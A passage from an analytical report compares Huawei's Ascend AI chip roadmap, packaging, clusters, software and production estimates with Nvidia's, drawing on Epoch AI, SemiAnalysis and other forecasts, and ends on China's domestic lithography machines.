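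Larger dies would add silicon, but yield limits their size, and Huawei already moved to smaller dies with the 950. It can instead put more dies in each package. The 950 has about 800 mm² of logic. If extra silicon had to provide the whole factor of three, the 970 would need about 2,400 mm², or six dies of the present size. The packager can test small dies and discard the bad ones before assembly, but each additional part is another chance to ruin the package. If each logic die and memory stack had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, a package with two dies and four stacks would succeed 94% of the time, and one with six dies and eight stacks would succeed 87% of the time. A failure in the larger package would also waste more than twice as many good parts.

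Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, rising to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Rubin also moves its input and output circuits onto separate small dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the main dies. Because Nvidia's logic is about twice as dense as Huawei's, Nvidia gains about twice as many transistors from the same amount of added silicon.

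### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads. The pads are much closer together than the solder bumps in most HBM, so engineers can split a single circuit between the two layers. This fits more transistors above each square millimetre of the package. It also replaces some long wires across the die with short vertical connections, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

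Huawei is using LogicFolding in phone chips first. It says its folded Kirin chip of 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI expects three more Kirin generations before LogicFolding reaches the Ascend line with the Ascend 990 in 2030.

Phone chips are a much easier place to begin because they are small. If Huawei stacks two dies without testing them first, both have to work, so the yield of the stack is the square of one die's yield. Using Epoch AI's illustrative 70% yield for a Kirin die, the results are:

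| Die | Area | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Nearly the largest possible die | 800 mm² | 12% | 1–2% |

These figures leave out failures in the bonding itself.

If dies were tested before stacking, about 24 out of 200 large dies would work, enough for 12 good stacks instead of one or two. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers together before cutting them, which can put a good die on top of a bad one. Other bonding machines place tested dies one by one. Huawei could also switch off faulty cores, as AI chipmakers already do. Heat is another difficulty, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds.

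Export controls don't cover most hybrid bonding machines, and China has some experience with the technique because its memory maker YMTC already uses it for storage chips. However, storage chips run cooler than logic chips and tolerate more defects.

Huawei expects the density of its Kirin chips to rise from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. It describes the last figure as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at the 2025 density would hold at most 310 million, so the 2031 target requires denser circuits or a third layer. Huawei's counting method also seems to produce high figures, since SemiAnalysis measured only 113 million in the 2025 Kirin 9030, about 27% less than Huawei's figure for that year.

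Nvidia will probably stack logic in its AI chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that if both layers use that process, Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an unstacked Ascend on N+4. The finer process accounts for about half of that nearly fourfold gap and the second layer for the rest. Huawei will therefore still have the process disadvantage when it starts stacking Ascend dies.

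### Clusters of thousands of chips

Huawei plans to compete with Nvidia in the 2020s by connecting more chips together. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley argues that the effective gap between the two companies is narrowing because whole systems now matter more than single chips, according to The Straits Times. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems.

The CloudMatrix 384 connects all its chips at a full speed of 0.4 terabytes a second each. Nvidia's current rack provides 0.9 terabytes a second for each of its 72 chips, and the Rubin version doubles that. Between current racks, the speed drops to 0.1 terabytes a second, so Nvidia relies on software to keep heavy communication within a rack.

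Huawei could not extend the CloudMatrix design to thousands of chips and has to use a hierarchy for its 8,192-chip system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD:

1. Each rack connects 64 chips.
2. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight groups.

Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into this network, but may not be able to send that much to a distant chip. In a hypothetical case where the links leaving a group can carry only a quarter of what its chips can send, each chip would get 0.25 terabytes a second when all of them send data to other groups at once. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest traffic local, as they do with Nvidia's racks.

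On paper, 8,192 chips at 2 petaflops each give 16.4 exaflops (16,400 petaflops) at FP4. Seventeen racks of B300s or about six and a half racks of Rubins would match that, while Huawei needs 128 racks for the chips alone. More racks need more cables, switches and optical parts, which consume power and can fail.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of system. They consist of many smaller networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The messages between experts are very small, so the speed of each link matters less.

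The Ascend 960 should make large systems easier to run. Huawei's new design connects 4,096 chips and reaches 8 exaflops at FP8, about the same as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD achieves with twice as many chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The new design converts electrical signals to light close to the chips, which replaces 40,000 plug-in optical modules with 5,500 larger units. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

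Huawei plans to link these systems into clusters of up to 512,000 chips, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). A cluster of that size would use about a third of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### CANN and DeepSeek

The usefulness of these systems depends on CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018 and which is its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Early Ascend chips were hard to program because they required code that applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers. CUDA programmers can instead write instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs many such threads in parallel. The 950 supports both styles, which makes Nvidia software easier to adapt. Huawei has also made CANN open source and supports common AI tools such as PyTorch and vLLM (Huawei, 2026). But AsiaOne reports that Huawei counts only 5,270 monthly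 active developers for its AI chips.

Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) examines the 950PR and the code DeepSeek has written for it, and calls Huawei's software ecosystem already mature. The two assessments may differ because DeepSeek's engineers can write their own low-level code for the chip, while an ordinary company needs software that works without that effort.

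DeepSeek's own experience has changed a great deal since it failed to train R2 on Ascend chips:

- **June 2026:** A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of data.
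- **September 2026:** DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 950DTs to run its models, The Straits Times reported. At the end of the month it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools.
- **October 2026:** Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reported that DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips.
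- **December 2026:** DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips for its customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The last item is strong evidence that Ascend chips are good enough for inference, because DeepSeek uses them in its live service and other companies can now inspect and reuse the code. DeepSeek said its operations had shown that Ascend could provide inference to the highest standards, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The published code alone does not show how Ascend's cost compares with Nvidia's.

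It is less certain that Chinese chips can handle training. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that they were still struggling with it, and in September leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips. The post-training run used 1,000 chips, whereas training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands.

A better test should come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If the training succeeds, Huawei's chips will have passed the test they failed with R2. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

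### How reliable the roadmaps have been

Huawei has mostly kept to its dates, but some specifications have changed:

| Product | First announcement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026, 2 petaflops at FP4 | launched 20 March 2026, 1.56 petaflops in its first card |
| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026, 144 GB | also listed with 96 GB |
| Ascend 960 | fourth quarter of 2027, 4 petaflops at FP4 | 960DT moved to the first quarter of 2027, 960PR to the third with 8 petaflops |
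| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028, 4 petaflops at FP8 and 8 at FP4 | 2028, 3.6 petaflops at FP8 and 14 at FP4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027, 1 TB of memory | densest racks reportedly delayed to 2028, possibly as little as 192 GB |

The 950PR arrived on time, but its first card was 22% slower than the announced chip, based on the figures in TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). The card uses a version with 28 working cores. Low yields may be part of the reason, since selling chips with fewer working cores lets Huawei use more of SMIC's imperfect dies. The 32-core version is also slower than announced, at 1.78 petaflops.

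The 970's target FP4 speed is 75% higher than the one Converge Digest listed in 2025, and its target FP8 speed is 10% lower. The new roadmap is therefore slightly worse for 2028 when measured in H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed.

Nvidia's plans have slipped too. It had manufacturing problems with its first 72-chip Blackwell racks, and the memory shortage is now forcing it to consider a weaker Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI allowed for Rubin Ultra being anywhere from no better than Rubin to twice as fast at FP4. Setbacks like these would reduce Huawei's lag without any progress in China.

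Huawei has an incentive to overstate its chips' specifications to win orders from customers who might otherwise wait for Nvidia. It also has an incentive to understate them to attract less attention from American regulators, and Cooter mentions suggestions that it has deliberately done so.

A chip's launch date is also a poor guide to when customers can buy it in quantity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips in September because it could not meet demand in China. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on the 950, even though the faster 960DT is due in early 2027, which may mean that it expects the 960DT to be scarce at first.

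## Models that estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Huawei does not publish its output of Ascend chips, so forecasters estimate it from the parts the company can get. The most detailed recent model, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, puts output at 1.5 million chips for the year. Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Other estimates range from 200,000 chips for 2025 to "a few million" for 2026. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much foreign memory and silicon Huawei has, and some count dies while others count finished chips.

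### From memory wafers to computing power

Most of the models start with HBM, because they take it to be the scarcest input. They estimate how much of it Huawei will get, subtract production losses, divide by what each chip needs and multiply by the chip's speed:

output in H100e = memory wafers × Huawei's share × working stacks per wafer ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield × H100e per chip

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how many Ascend 950DTs Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Its published assumptions and results imply roughly these steps:

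1. CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. A full year at that rate would be 360,000 wafers.
2. CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Allowing for both cuts the estimate by a factor of four, to about 90,000 wafers.
3. Huawei gets 75% of these and everything from the smaller XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That comes to about 76,500 wafers.
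4. The wafers supply about 960,000 working stacks, or 12 to 13 per wafer after losses.
5. At four stacks per chip, Huawei can make 240,000 950DTs.
6. Each is worth about 0.505 H100e, so together they provide about 121,000 H100e.

A forecaster who skipped the second step would expect nearly a million 950DTs.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Chinese HBM goes into less than a sixth of the 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI matches each type of memory with the chip that can use it:

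| Chip and memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory that CXMT could supply | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C, mostly stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 0.80 | 344,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | – | 884,000 |

The total here differs slightly from Epoch AI's median of 880,000 H100e because of rounding. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

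The old 910C is faster than the new 950 by this measure, so chips with foreign HBM make up about a third of the units but 43% of the computing power. Huawei can't make more of those chips once the stockpile is gone. The other 990,000 chips, which could all use Chinese memory, provide about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, because it makes four times as many chips and each is nearly seven times as fast. These estimates are uncertain, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, it produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

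### Checks against shipments and revenue

Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, and their number comes from Huawei's own plan. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported in March that, according to two insiders, Huawei intended to ship around 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year. Huawei had sent samples to customers in January, and mass production was due to begin in April, with full shipments in the second half of the year. Epoch AI uses the 750,000 as its estimate for the 950PR. It notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This is weaker support than an independent estimate would give, because both figures depend on Huawei's plans.

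Actual shipments are a better test. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. That is possible if the 950PR arrived on schedule.

The expected revenue fits less well. Huawei forecast about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026. At Morgan Stanley's price of $10,000, the 430,000 910Cs would bring in $4.3 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in another $6.4 billion. That leaves $1.3 billion for 750,000 950PRs, or about $1,700 each, which is implausibly cheap.

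A likely explanation is that Huawei planned to sell far fewer 950DTs in 2026. Tom's Hardware didn't expect the chip until the fourth quarter, and a SemiWiki forum post gives a production goal of about 100,000 for the year. Sales of 100,000 950DTs would leave $5.7 billion in revenue for the 950PR, or a more believable $7,600 per chip. A forum post is weak evidence, and Huawei may also use some chips in its own data centres without recording a sale. But if the goal is right, Huawei's total for 2026 would be about 1.3 million chips and 770,000 H100e, still more than 3% of Nvidia's output.

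Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Chinese memory, smuggling and 2030

Epoch AI also ran its model with different supplies of memory:

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 million | less than 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | about 0.5% |
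| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very high Chinese HBM production | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The model runs with only Chinese HBM leave out the 950PR, which has slower memory, so they understate what China could make from Chinese parts. Including the 950PR would quadruple the total for 2026. Epoch AI leaves chips with slower memory out of its estimates for later years, although Huawei has since announced another one, the 960PR.

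For 2028, Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65% as other Chinese designers buy more. It also assumes Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM and makes chips equivalent to nearly 100 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei does with Chinese HBM.

The smuggling scenario is a stress test. Epoch AI considers the amount of smuggled memory in it implausible, since that memory would cost over $40 billion even at Epoch's low price of $15 a gigabyte. At the roughly $167 a gigabyte that a Shenzhen broker described, it would cost more than $440 billion.

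Huawei would also need enough logic dies to use all that memory. An Ascend 960 is worth about 1 H100e, so 11 million H100e means about 11 million chips. If doubling the 950's speed takes twice the silicon, each chip would need four dies of about 400 mm². At 51 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, SMIC would have to start about 72,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below will be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, for all customers, and calls the estimate conservative. Unless yields improve or capacity grows well beyond that, a shortage of logic dies could stop Huawei before it reached 11%.

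Epoch AI makes only a rough calculation for 2030. It uses its optimistic case of 600,000 Chinese HBM wafers a month by the end of that year and assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. Huawei had not published specifications for that chip when Epoch AI built the model, so Epoch AI assumed 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 petaflops at 4-bit precision, which suggests about 8 petaflops at 8-bit. The result is 12 to 18 million H100e, which would be about 3 million to 4.5 million chips. Huawei has since announced 7.2 petaflops at 8-bit, which would lower the H100e result by a tenth if the memory stayed the same.

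The comparison for 2030 also keeps Nvidia's output at its 2028 level. If that output instead grew by 50% a year after 2028, much more slowly than Epoch AI expects it to grow until then, Huawei's share in 2030 would be about 5% to 8%.

### Memory supply and chip design

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two main factors:

gap in output = gap in working HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

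The amount of working HBM depends on the number of memory wafers and how many good stacks they yield. The design of the chips determines how much computing power there is per gigabyte of HBM.

| Year | Gap in working HBM | Gap in computing power per gigabyte | Gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

Chinese memory production improves enormously in this forecast, but Huawei's position relative to Nvidia only doubles. A forecast based on memory production alone would show Huawei catching up much faster.

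Huawei's own designs cause part of the growing gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. The 96-gigabyte 950DT provides about 0.0053 H100e per gigabyte, while the 288-gigabyte 960 provides about 0.0035, a third less. If Huawei kept the 950DT's memory-to-compute ratio, the 2028 gap would be about 6 times instead of 9, and Huawei would get about 50% more computing power from the same HBM. But each unit of computing power would have less memory, and Huawei would need more logic dies from SMIC, which Epoch AI warns could make logic the scarcest input.

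The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. In 2026, Huawei's chips provide slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so nearly all of the 71-fold gap in total bandwidth comes from the shortage of HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's chips provide 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei's, and the gap in total bandwidth narrows to 32-fold.

### Earlier models

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that memory would limit Huawei's chip production. They estimated that Huawei had enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly 500,000 910Bs, but too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them all. They forecast 805,000 chips for the year.

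They expected output to fall in 2026. Without more foreign memory, CXMT's 2 million stacks would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. With unlimited memory, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million.

IDC's count for the first six months of 2026 was already about twice what Patel and colleagues had forecast for the whole year. They had clearly stated that their forecast assumed Huawei would no longer have Korean memory, but it still did. They had also dismissed chips with slower memory, but Epoch AI expects one such chip, the 950PR, to make up half of Huawei's units. Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about Chinese HBM than Epoch AI, which expects about half as many stacks in 2026.

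In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire asked whether Huawei could compete even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. The analysis did not calculate Huawei's output from its inputs.

| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, generous case | Nvidia | Generous case as share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
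| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the generous case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share of computing power falls by more than half. Huawei switches from the 910C to the slower 950, so the combined computing power of the chips it makes grows only about threefold. Nvidia makes more than twice as many chips and moves to much faster ones. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would give it less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

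McGuire's generous figure for 2025 was about right. McGuire called it double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire also said SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that seems to be SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. McGuire's main conclusion still holds despite this mistake because McGuire tested it against the higher numbers. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is midway between McGuire's two cases.

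McGuire was arguing against the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Patel and colleagues wanted stricter controls on memory, so both had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. McGuire's generous case is less vulnerable to that bias than the median case.

### Official American estimates

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him more fully as saying that capacity would be "at or below 200,000". He also warned lawmakers not to take comfort in this, because China was investing heavily to increase production.

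The estimate of 200,000 chips probably left out those with important foreign parts, as Epoch AI suspects. Kessler did not mention this limit in the quoted remarks, but the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 in an August letter as what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously".

Six months later, in a December letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited a Bloomberg report of a much higher forecast of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg reported that the decision to allow H200 sales had taken this forecast into account. But 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the whole foreign stockpile of 13 million. Whoever made the forecast may have considered only the supply of logic dies, since SemiAnalysis also got a high number, more than 5 million, when it ignored the memory shortage.

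A policymaker who relied on the first estimate would have underestimated how many Ascends Chinese companies could buy in 2025, and one who relied on the second would have overestimated how well Huawei could compete with Nvidia in 2026.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Epoch AI also estimated about 800,000, but it relied heavily on SemiAnalysis, so only IDC's count provides a separate check.

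| Estimate for 2025 | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | at most 200,000 chips | probably only chips from a Chinese supply chain |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 chips | 910C only |
| JP Morgan | 600,000–650,000 dies | large dies from Chinese factories |
| Bernstein | 700,000 chips | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 chips | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
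| IDC, after the year ended | 812,000 chips | all Huawei AI chips shipped in China |

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported that the company was expected to double its 910C output to 600,000 in 2026. Gulf News reproduced the report as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Epoch AI now thinks Huawei already made about 600,000 in 2025.

The dies in JP Morgan's estimate would be enough for 300,000 to 325,000 910Cs, almost exactly Bloomberg's number. Perhaps both figures cover only chips with dies made in China, and Huawei made the rest from its stock of TSMC dies, but the match could also be a coincidence.

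Counting dies as chips can double a forecast, because some Ascend chips contain two dies. Tom's Hardware treated JP Morgan's die count as close to the number of finished processors, which works for the single-die 910B but not for the two-die 910C. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, not counting those lost in packaging.

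Epoch AI's estimates for the three years are:

| Year | 910B | 910C | 950 | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 400,000 | 50,000 | – | 450,000 | 180,000 |
| 2025 | 200,000 | 600,000 | – | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| 2026 | – | 430,000 | 1.07 million | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Estimates of 910B shipments in 2024 also vary. Most analysts put them at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. From 2025 to 2026, the number of chips rises by 88% but their total computing power rises by only 66%, because Huawei replaces many 910Cs with slower 950s. Unit totals therefore overstate how fast Huawei is progressing.

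### The assumptions that matter most

For 2026, the most important assumption is that Huawei delivers its planned 950PRs. The table changes one part of Epoch AI's estimate at a time and keeps Nvidia's output at 23 million H100e:

| Change | Huawei's output in H100e | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 884,000 | 3.8% |
| Half as many 950PRs | 695,000 | 3.0% |
| 950PRs 22% slower, like the first card | 801,000 | 3.5% |
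| No 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 763,000 | 3.3% |
| Huawei received 70% of the HBM stockpile instead of 80% | 780,000 | 3.4% |

If all four changes applied at once, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 430,000 H100s, or 1.9% of Nvidia's output. The delays at CXMT therefore have little effect on Huawei's output in 2026.

A shortage of logic dies could also limit production. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in 2026. At Epoch AI's example yields, the same wafers could produce about 3 million of the smaller 950 dies, enough for about 1.2 million 950s after 20% packaging losses. That is slightly more than the 1.07 million in Epoch AI's estimate. But the 430,000 910Cs would also need more than a million large dies, and Huawei had used up most of its TSMC stock. Huawei would therefore run short of logic dies before reaching 1.5 million chips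 on JP Morgan's numbers, but would have plenty on SemiAnalysis's much higher numbers.

The speed of CXMT's expansion matters far more by 2028. With steady growth between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, CXMT would start about 726,000 HBM wafers in time for chips finished in 2028. A one-year delay in the expansion would cut this to about 385,000. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would then fall by nearly half, to about 0.5% of Nvidia's, before any effect on yield.

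Nvidia's plans also affect the ratio. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be Nvidia's main product in 2028. If the chip's speed reached the top of its estimated range, it would be nearly twice the median estimate, and Huawei's share would fall by almost half. If Nvidia cut the chip's memory from 256 to 192 gigabytes, it could make a third more chips from the same amount of HBM.

None of these changes brings Huawei's output close to Nvidia's by 2028. To reach even a tenth of Nvidia's output, Huawei would need about ten times as much usable HBM as Epoch AI expects China to provide, or chips that do far more with each gigabyte.

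### Cambricon, Alibaba, Hygon and others

Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025, but a much larger share of their computing power. Tom's Hardware lists shipments by company, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives cumulative totals from which one can calculate the average H100e of the smaller companies' chips. Combining them gives these estimates for 2025:

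| Company | Chips shipped | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | about 0.65 | 530,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 265,000 | 0.15 | 40,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 0.26 | 30,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 0.24 | 16,000 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 0.13 | 15,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 0.17 | 14,000 |
| Iluvatar | 49,000 | 0.18 | 9,000 |

Huawei provided about 80% of this computing power. The estimates for its rivals are rough, because companies sell several models and publish few specifications. ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate for all the main Chinese designers is 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei also accounts for close to 80% of that total.

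Alibaba's T-Head is second in units because Alibaba started early and needs many chips itself, according to the research firm Omdia in Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*. But its chips are much weaker than Huawei's. ChinaTalk counts 470,000 T-Head chips to date, which together have about as much computing power as 88,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

The best data come from Cambricon, which publishes its sales volume. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. That is more than four times its 2024 sales. The average price was about $8,500. JP Morgan had expected Cambricon to get only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025. The forecast may have been too low, or Cambricon may have sold many chips with dies from older stock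 or foreign foundries.

Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the 590 and its successor, the 690. Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast of 20.9 billion yuan implies sales of only about 356,000 chips at the 2025 average price, or fewer if the faster 690 costs more. That is close to JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 dies. Even 500,000 chips as fast as the 590 would add only about 130,000 H100 equivalents, 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei.

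Counting these companies would not narrow the gap with the United States much, because Nvidia has American rivals too. The Chinese companies in the table add about 23% to Huawei's computing power for 2025, while McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone add 34% to Nvidia's.

Huawei's rivals need the same Chinese factories and memory. The House committee's December letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to prioritize Huawei's orders. If Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM in 2028 were 50% instead of 65%, its output from Chinese HBM would fall by about 20%. Other Chinese designers could use the memory Huawei lost, and if they used it as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese companies together could make about 1.5 million H100e from Chinese HBM that year.

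## Reports on the lithography machines China has built

The production models assume that SMIC and CXMT will keep expanding, which they have so far done by adding ASML machines. Chinese chip factories are now testing a Chinese-built immersion DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has an EUV prototype that produces light but has not yet made a chip. Most of what outsiders know about either machine comes from a few anonymous sources.

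### Immersion machines from Shanghai

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography since 2002 and has sold few machines. Its tools can make 90 nm chips for home appliances and some cars, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* SMEE does best in i-line machines, an older type for simple chips, but CSIS puts its share of the worldwide i-line market at only 4%. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in the factory.

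Yuliangsheng, a younger Shanghai company backed by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, has gone further. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV machine. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), the machine is meant for 28 nm chips, but SMIC hopes to make 7 nm chips with it by multipatterning. It might also manage 5 nm, at lower yields. Most of the machine's parts were Chinese, but Yuliangsheng still imported some.

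PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine* likens the machine to ASML's Twinscan NXT:1950i, released in 2008. heise online's *7 nanometers* points out that SMIC could not use it to make finer chips than it already makes. It would instead be valuable as a replacement for ASML machines, especially if Western governments further restrict sales or servicing.

In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed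 teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), from DIGITIMES, reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July and that chip factories were validating them.

Reuters called this mass production, though five machines is a small number for that term. According to Euronext's *China begins making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, The Information's sources thought the system needed more testing before mass production and still lagged in performance and reliability.

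ASML makes about 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Aishengna's planned output is therefore about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 15% in 2027. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need nine years to match the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024.

Twenty machines could still support substantial 7 nm production if they worked well. If, for illustration, one machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, and each 7 nm wafer had to go through it 35 times, it could support about 1,400 wafers a month. Twenty could support about 29,000, nearly half of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2026. At half the speed and half the running time, they would support only 7,200.

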